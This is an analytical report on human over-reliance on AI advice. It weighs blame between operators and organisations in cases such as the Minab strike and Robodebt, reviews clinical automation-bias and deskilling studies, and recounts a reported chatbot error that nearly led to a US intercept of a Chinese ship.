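The argument from numbers also has a weakness, because few of the three million users brief a commander, choose a target or are otherwise in a position to start a war. For catastrophic harm, attackers should be compared with this much smaller group. The case for equal weight then depends on how much authority the group has, how often its members' errors coincide and whether anyone checks their work. The total number of users is better evidence about cumulative harm, such as wrongful prosecutions or fatal crashes,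 where each case is serious but none is catastrophic by the developers' standards.

### What AI adds to human error

Jacquelyn Schneider directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once a US Air Force intelligence officer. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and the analyst can see much less about the sources.

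Some tools do show sources. Google reportedly places citation markers beside web material in GenAI.mil, but the operator still has to open the source and judge it, and a fluent answer gives them less reason to. An inexperienced analyst's weak report may once have looked weak, but a chatbot can make it as polished as an expert's. Dehghani told Defense One that AI "washes away signals about who the author is", which readers use to judge how far to trust a document. Princeton researchers found in February 2026 that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

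AI also speeds up work, which can leave less time to check each answer. A former senior military official told Defense One that commanders demand more and more targets as a conflict goes on. If AI produces candidate targets faster than people can review them, the reviewers will have to work faster or fall behind. Errors can also spread further, because a fault in a common model can mislead many analysts on the same day, not just the readers of one analyst's report.

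With or without AI, the operator's authority and the pressure to give a commander an answer both come from the organisation. The Post Office case shows that people trusted a machine over strong contrary evidence long before chatbots existed. AI also does not necessarily increase the total number of errors. In the worked example, the total fell by almost two-thirds, despite some new errors.

Someone who says that people always made mistakes can therefore fairly ask for the net harm, meaning the harm AI adds minus the harm it prevents. A favourable result would be a good reason to keep using the tool, but it would not show that the new errors are harmless. Those errors occur in cases that people would have got right on their own, so an organisation may have had little reason to build a later check that would catch them.

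## The case that the organisation is at fault

Employers decide how many cases an operator handles, who keeps the data current and what happens to someone who overrules the tool. If those decisions leave no realistic chance of catching an error, even a careful operator will let it through. On this view, the employer's decisions cause the harm, and a threat model that sorts users into careless and malicious leaves them out.

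### Workload, targets and penalties

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data-protection supervisor, describes several public offices where staff were required to check a system in use but mostly could not. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

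Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to compare tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many skipped this step because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. By the supervisor's account, these employees had the power and the understanding to override the system, so more training would probably not have helped.

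Even without setting a target, an employer may influence how staff use AI recommendations. In a 2025 experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests above fairness, including when those interests were only implicit.

In war, people are under pressure to work fast. Former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the targeting systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If a commander judges performance by the number of strikes, a reviewer who spends an extra ten minutes on a target will look slow.

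### Crootof's case against the Pentagon

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, applies this reasoning to the strike on the school in Minab. She published the essay in April, before anyone had established what part AI played in the strike. She thinks AI's part matters less than how the Pentagon selects targets.

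Her first premise is that such mistakes are old and well understood. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after its combat system gave the plane a fighter jet's icon. The crew had data that contradicted the icon. US strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, both times after operators read ambiguous information as confirming a legitimate target. AI can multiply these errors by increasing the number of targets each operator handles.

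She then argues that careful design can prevent most of them, and that the Pentagon had begun this work. In 2022 it published a plan for reducing civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies, cut the posts and closed the institutions that supported them.

Her last premise is that the Pentagon has little incentive to do better. Neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and military contractors are protected from product liability. She therefore wants a system for compensating victims, partly to give the military a reason to avoid accidents.

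These premises support blaming the Pentagon for running a risk it knew how to reduce, but they do not establish that the abandoned programme would have stopped this strike. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. It also found that special operations succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. This is good evidence that caution need not reduce military success, but Crootof gives no figures for mistaken strikes before and after 2022.

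The "not AI" in her title also goes further than her argument. If AI multiplies mistakes, it is part of the cause, even though only the people who chose to use it can be held responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her premises are that designers, managers and regulators share control of the system with the operator, but that the public and the press still focus on the nearest human.

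At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the reactor, and managers had put up with a recurring clog for weeks rather than shut the plant down.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the pilots mishandled the resulting stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

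Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot as a pair, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The makers of a decision-support tool have a similar defence, since they can always say the tool only made a recommendation.

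Her examples of modern AI are all cars that drive or steer themselves, not tools that advise a person. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled. The safety driver was the one who faced possible criminal charges. But she had been watching a television show, according to the European Union paper, and investigators faulted both her and Uber's arrangements for keeping drivers attentive.

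Elish has good evidence that people can be blamed out of proportion to their control, but a scapegoat may still have made a serious mistake. She accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident, and says she is writing about perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

She also gives the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. When it gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story came out, almost two years after the first overdose. Deciding whether an operator is a crumple zone therefore requires finding out what that operator could see and do.

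### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risk of bad algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

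Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies require. They accept wrong advice, overrule good advice, and often do no better when the advice comes with an explanation. He also argues that the policies reassure officials and the public anyway, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. He concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools and shift the blame from leaders to front-line staff.

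Green's best example is a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change.

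The first premise is a strong objection to treating human review as a guarantee, but a weaker one to treating it as partial protection, because an unreliable reviewer still catches some errors. The person in the worked example kept to their own judgement in 15 of the 50 cases that the AI got wrong. Green himself calls it an open question how far better design and training could improve oversight.

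The second premise is harder to test, because it concerns what governments would have done without the rules. Some might have rejected the tools, while others might have tried to save money by using them with no human review.

Green's proposed remedy holds up despite both doubts. He would keep human oversight, but require an agency to use experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, to show beforehand that people can oversee the specific tool. The agency would also have to publish its case and win public approval. The experiments will show whether Green is too pessimistic about oversight.

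### Whom the blame protects

Three weeks after the Minab strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and compile target lists. This account clears the AI companies and the Pentagon's AI programme, and spreads the blame over a large group of unnamed analysts. But "humans" could equally mean the commanders who set the pace, and Albergotti does raise the worry that reviewers under pressure will approve targets without time to vet them.

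A different version emerged in September, when Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays that investigators cited flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, adds that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven targeting platform to flag outdated information. It also reports that Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

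The other detail is the best evidence for the organisational view. An American analyst had done the job properly, noticing by 2019 that the site had changed and recording it. The organisation failed to pass this on, as the record was in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.

Blaming the operator protects the people who bought and built the tool. After a false face match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The leaders who chose the tool, and whoever let the data go stale, also avoid blame if it falls on the tool itself.

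Blaming the organisation can also excuse someone who ignored plain evidence, and if nobody names the responsible managers, no one is held accountable. Organisations also control much of the evidence about themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, describes an example.

The EU's data-protection supervisor wants investigators to ask why a controller had so many alerts instead of why the controller missed one. That should make staff more willing to report mistakes. The change could go too far, however. Skitka's group found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, and an employer that never holds operators responsible gives up that benefit.

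### Operators who catch the error

The main reply to the organisational view is that people working under the same conditions do not all make the same mistakes. In the 1992 cockpit experiment, a quarter of the pilots with the automated checklist did not shut down the wrong engine. If some people resist bad advice even in a badly designed system, employers may be able to select such people or teach others to do the same.

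De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found evidence of such resistance in a real workplace. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with the correct scores for calls up to December 2017.

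Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a case the tool marked for mandatory investigation. They still sent only 66% of those cases for investigation, and only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest.

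This is a counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, although most of the scoring errors were small. It counts less clearly against the organisational view. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could still open the original records, which showed the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The county had provided both advantages. The researchers also wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

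Being willing to refuse advice also doesn't mean knowing when to refuse it. American judges vary widely in how often they follow risk scores, but Green cites evidence that their departures from the scores are often harmful, with judges detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing.

### Telling the two causes apart

Telling whether operators or their organisation caused the errors requires comparing different operators under the same conditions, and the same operators under different conditions. Suppose ten reviewers each see 100 wrong recommendations. With one minute per case, the best reviewer accepts 50 and the worst accepts 70. With five minutes per case, on a similar set, they accept 10 and 30. The extra time prevents 40 errors per reviewer, while replacing the worst reviewer with the best prevents 20, so the time limit is the bigger problem. If the best accepted 10 and the worst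 70 under both time limits, the employer should look at hiring and training instead.

Each reviewer has to see many cases, because a few lucky guesses can make an average reviewer look exceptional. The result also depends on the range of people and conditions in the comparison. If an employer gives everyone the same poor training, its operators may all perform alike, and training will seem not to matter. The organisation may also have caused even a large difference between operators by training only some of them.

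After an accident, investigators can show other qualified people the same screen and data the operator had, for the same amount of time, without telling them what happened. If most of them make the same mistake, disciplining the operator will achieve little, but if most avoid it, the operator's own conduct needs explaining. Records of earlier overrides would also help, especially if they show that managers punished people for overriding the tool.

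The evidence so far on Minab is mixed. A reviewer who relied on the main database could not have seen the 2019 correction, but Albergotti reports that an internet search could have revealed the school. Whether a competent reviewer would have made that search depends on how many targets each person had to clear and how long they had for each one.

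## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Medicine has the best measurements of over-reliance because researchers can give many doctors the same case with the same wrong advice and compare their answers with an established diagnosis. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians much less accurate, and it affected beginners more than experienced staff. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary hospital work, where AI tools have also helped radiologists find more cancers.

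### The mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The radiologists believed that a new AI product was advising them, but the researchers had simulated it to control when it erred. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign findings to probable cancer and helps doctors decide what to do next.

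The simulated AI suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

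The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. Thomas Dratsch said it was surprising that the wrong advice affected even them. The inexperienced group was the most likely to follow the tool when it suggested too serious a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests.

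The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not test how well the radiologists did without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. The harm was smaller still if the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder than the others.

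Some of the tendency to follow wrong AI advice may have little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. In the cooperation game run by Klingbeil's group, however, only the AI label made a difference, so the influence of the source may depend on the task.

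### Why the laboratory rate is not the hospital rate

The harm from wrong advice in a hospital depends on how often the tool errs, how often clinicians accept its errors and whether anyone catches the mistake later. Dratsch and colleagues set the error rate themselves, at 12 in 40 (30%). No patient's care depended on the answers, so there were no later checks to measure.

The choice of error rate makes a large difference. Based on the figures above, inexperienced radiologists would get 62% of mammograms right with a tool that errs 30% of the time, and 77% with one that errs 5% of the time. This adjustment assumes that they would accept the same share of errors from either tool. Frequent errors can make people more cautious, so clinicians using a better tool could see fewer errors but accept a larger share of them.

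Sánchez considers a 30% error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use. That may be fair for breast-screening software, but the same review describes a much worse tool, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

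### Correct answers that clinicians gave up

The answer-first design gives a better measure of the harm. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) used it in Sweden between September 2023 and June 2024 for *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 259 primary-care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities attributed to a fictitious AI. The probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three.

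Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but it fell from 41% to 25% on the three photographs with wrong advice. The researchers published every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

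When participants first gave the right answer and then saw wrong advice, they abandoned their answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how often competent people over-rely on AI, but the figure probably overstates the AI's influence. In 284 other cases, participants abandoned a right answer even though the AI agreed with it. People sometimes judge a difficult picture differently the second time, so some of the 174 answers would have changed anyway. The three photographs were also harder than the rest, and many of the first answers may have been little more than guesses.

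Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Participants kept or chose a wrong answer in 746 cases where the AI could have corrected them, more than four times the number of harmful switches.

Harmful switches made up 3% of all answers in the ear study and 7% in the pathology experiment on tumour cells. But the advice in the ear study was wrong on only three of 21 photographs, so the rate there could not have exceeded 6% even if every participant had given up every correct answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that an earlier review of several medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

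Their 2026 paper examines the same pathology experiment in more detail. The experts had a time limit on half of the images. Because the task was to estimate a percentage, the researchers could measure partial reliance as well as complete switches. For example, an expert who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5.

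On average, the experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when time was short. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, but a bad prediction can make an expert's answer less accurate without replacing it. A count of complete switches would miss that effect.

### When the tool flags nothing

The experiments so far mostly concern commission errors. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham studied omission errors, using a commercial AI tool and real mistakes it had made. Ten breast-screening readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later.

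On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine a mark on the screen and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer, its output looks the same as it does for a healthy breast.

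Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers examined the missed cancers slightly less closely when they had AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This small difference may not explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may instead have looked at the suspicious area but trusted the tool too much, deciding the area was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

This study used a real AI and included a comparison without AI assistance, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked. But its rate does not apply to a clinic, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that the AI often got wrong (28 of the 60).

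### How much experience protects

Two more studies from 2026 compare trainees with more experienced clinicians. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers had made a deliberately misleading version of every estimate. Half the residents were in their first three years, and the other half were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

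*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a real tool that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the tool. The researchers included cases that the tool got wrong.

| Study | AI | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
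|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated, made to err | Right advice, then wrong advice | 79.7% to 19.8% | 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated, made to err | No advice, then wrong advice | 35% to 17% | 56% to 36% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, 2026 | AI-generated estimates, made to err | Right advice, then wrong advice | 77.3% to 45.3% | 90.7% to 89.3% |
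| Leroy and colleagues, 2026 | Real, with cases chosen for its errors | Right advice, then wrong advice | 68.75% to 0% | 56.25% to 66.67% |

In all four studies, the most experienced group was more accurate than the least experienced after wrong advice, but this doesn't mean that experience always makes people resist the advice. In the ear study, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points among physicians with at least 11 years of experience, slightly more than the 18-point drop among students. The physicians still did better, mainly because they knew more to begin with. They lost about a third of their original accuracy, while the students lost about half.

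The senior residents in the breast-imaging study did hardly any worse when the risk estimate was misleading, although they had far less experience than the veterans in the mammography experiment. The case format probably helped, because the written reports already described what the scans showed, and a resident who knew what those findings meant could see that the estimate did not fit. The misleading estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in the image themselves.

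The senior residents' confidence in the estimates supports this. On a five-point scale, their median rating was 5 for the sound estimates and 1 for the misleading ones, which is close to appropriate reliance. The junior residents' median rating fell only from 4 to 3. They did worst when the AI gave a low risk estimate for a cancer, recommending the right next step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% after a sound estimate. Each of those percentages is based on only about 25 decisions.

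The autism result looks dramatic but rests on even less evidence. Based on the published percentages, trainees made only four decisions after seeing wrong advice, and they got all four wrong. Trained clinicians made six such decisions and got four right. They also did worse than the trainees when the tool was right, possibly because they rejected good advice, but with so few decisions the difference could easily be chance. Both groups felt confident whether or not the tool was correct.

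Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Relying less on the AI prevents some harmful switches but can also mean missing useful corrections, as many participants in the ear study did.

These results suggest that expertise helps most when clinicians can easily see what is wrong with the advice. Knowing about AI is not enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

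### Better screening despite over-reliance

AI improved breast cancer screening in a Swedish trial, despite clinicians' readiness to follow wrong advice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a real AI tool assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

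Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez also cites an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the laboratory studies measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial averages over all cases. In an invented example, the AI flags cancer in 850 of 1,000 women who have breast cancer and misses it in the other 150.

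| Cancers | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags them | 850 | 630 | 745 |
| AI misses them | 150 | 110 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

With AI, radiologists find 115 more of the cancers the AI flags and 50 fewer of those it misses. Their detection rate on the missed cancers falls from 73% to 40%, about as much as in the Nottingham study, but their overall rate rises from 74% to 80.5%, much as it did in Sweden. The AI is still a clear improvement, but 50 women get a false all-clear even though radiologists would have found their cancers without it.

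The Swedish trial cannot show whether there were such women, because each mammogram went through only one of the two procedures. Its results do limit how much extra harm there could have been overall. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers should have become more common if over-reliance had caused radiologists to miss many more cancers than the AI helped them find. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

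The Swedish trial also used the AI differently from the mammography experiment, in which a wrong suggestion went straight to a radiologist working alone. In Sweden, the AI could send a suspicious mammogram to two radiologists, which sometimes added a human check. But it also removed one from most examinations. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single radiologist. The same review reports that detection in routine screening rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. None of the Swedish analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness.

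Better advice does not always produce better decisions. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked area at a glance, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits the senior residents' success with written findings.

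### Whether doctors lose skill

Over-reliance may also erode doctors' skills. They would then do worse without the tool and be less able to notice its errors, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators.

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which these tools raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

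Zhou also reviews the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that prompted alarm about lost skill. Four Polish centres introduced a real AI tool in late 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

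The study's design leaves room for other explanations. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether the patients examined without AI after its introduction were chosen at random. The patients before and after also differed, though one difference makes the result look stronger. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly.

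Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that workload might explain the doctors' apparent loss of skill. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these growths matter more for cancer.

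Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a real AI tool. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a related measure that does not require laboratory analysis. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Neither group's share after removal differed significantly from its share before AI, though a modest loss remains possible.

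Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone. That would make it a temporary dependence rather than a lasting loss of skill. A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this explanation. It found no decline in doctors' performance in unaided examinations over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. However, the doctors may have improved through practice during that time, which could have hidden some loss.

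The benefit of the tool is also less certain outside trials. The experienced Norwegian doctors had no measurable benefit from it, and Zhou's own hospital in California stopped using one after a three-month trial showed no improvement. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found a benefit for doctors at every skill level. A lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is possible but so far unproven.

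### Recorded harm to patients

There are few public records of clinicians harming patients by relying too much on AI. The closest evidence is complaints and legal claims in the UK, which do not establish that the AI or the clinician's trust in it caused an injury.

Patient Safety Learning, citing the Health Service Journal, reports that the regulator for UK doctors received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which was still open. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

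The small number of cases is weak evidence of safety because this kind of harm is hard to trace. A patient's record normally contains the doctor's final diagnosis but not the one the doctor would have made without the tool. A missed cancer may take two years to appear and then look like any other missed cancer. Diagnostic errors already kill or permanently disable an estimated 795,000 people a year in the United States, so even several thousand cases involving AI would not stand out. Sánchez supports a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a tool's recommendation, which would give investigators evidence to examine.

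## Intelligence analysis: how a false report reaches commanders

An intelligence analyst may never find out what was in a ship's hold, whereas doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. The public learns even less, because governments keep the evidence and the mistakes secret. The false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 is a rare exception. Four people gave CNN the details anonymously, and it published the story on 18 September.

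### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) summarises the story step by step for a shipping news site. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage where CNN says how many sources it has for each claim.

| Step | What the sources told CNN | Not publicly known |
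|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list | The wording of the question, and what the analyst already suspected |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme | What the cargo really was, and whether the chatbot showed its sources |
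| Report | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military | Whether anyone reviewed it first |
| Planning | All four described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air | Who gave the orders, and how long after the report |
| Discovery | Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that it relied on a chatbot's mistake | Who the officials were, and what made them look |

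Accounts differ on the analyst's role. The Jerusalem Post reported that a special operations analyst found that AI had generated the report. But in the CNN passage that Slashdot quotes, officials examined "the report put together by a special operations command analyst", which implies that the analyst wrote the report and other people discovered the error. The Jerusalem Post's next sentence mentions the chatbot "used by the analyst", which fits CNN's version better.

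The analyst is harder to classify as an operator because CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. People familiar with US military AI thought it was probably a commercial model under another name, according to *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), in the Chinese-language edition of the state-run Global Times (环球时报). Such a model could still be an approved tool on a secret network, in which case the analyst was an ordinary operator doing the job. An analyst who pasted secret material into a public chatbot would be closer to a curious operator, and would have broken far more serious rules.

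The analyst made a commission error by acting on wrong advice. Whether it was also automation bias depends on what contrary evidence the analyst could see. Officials found the mistake without boarding the ship, so someone in the military had access to evidence against the report, or could see that nothing supported it. The analyst may not have had the same access. The manifest may also have been ambiguous enough that a person working without the AI tool would have misread it too.

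Officials have explained little about the incident, and Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. Their letter cites public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning an invented answer, so it does not independently confirm CNN's story.

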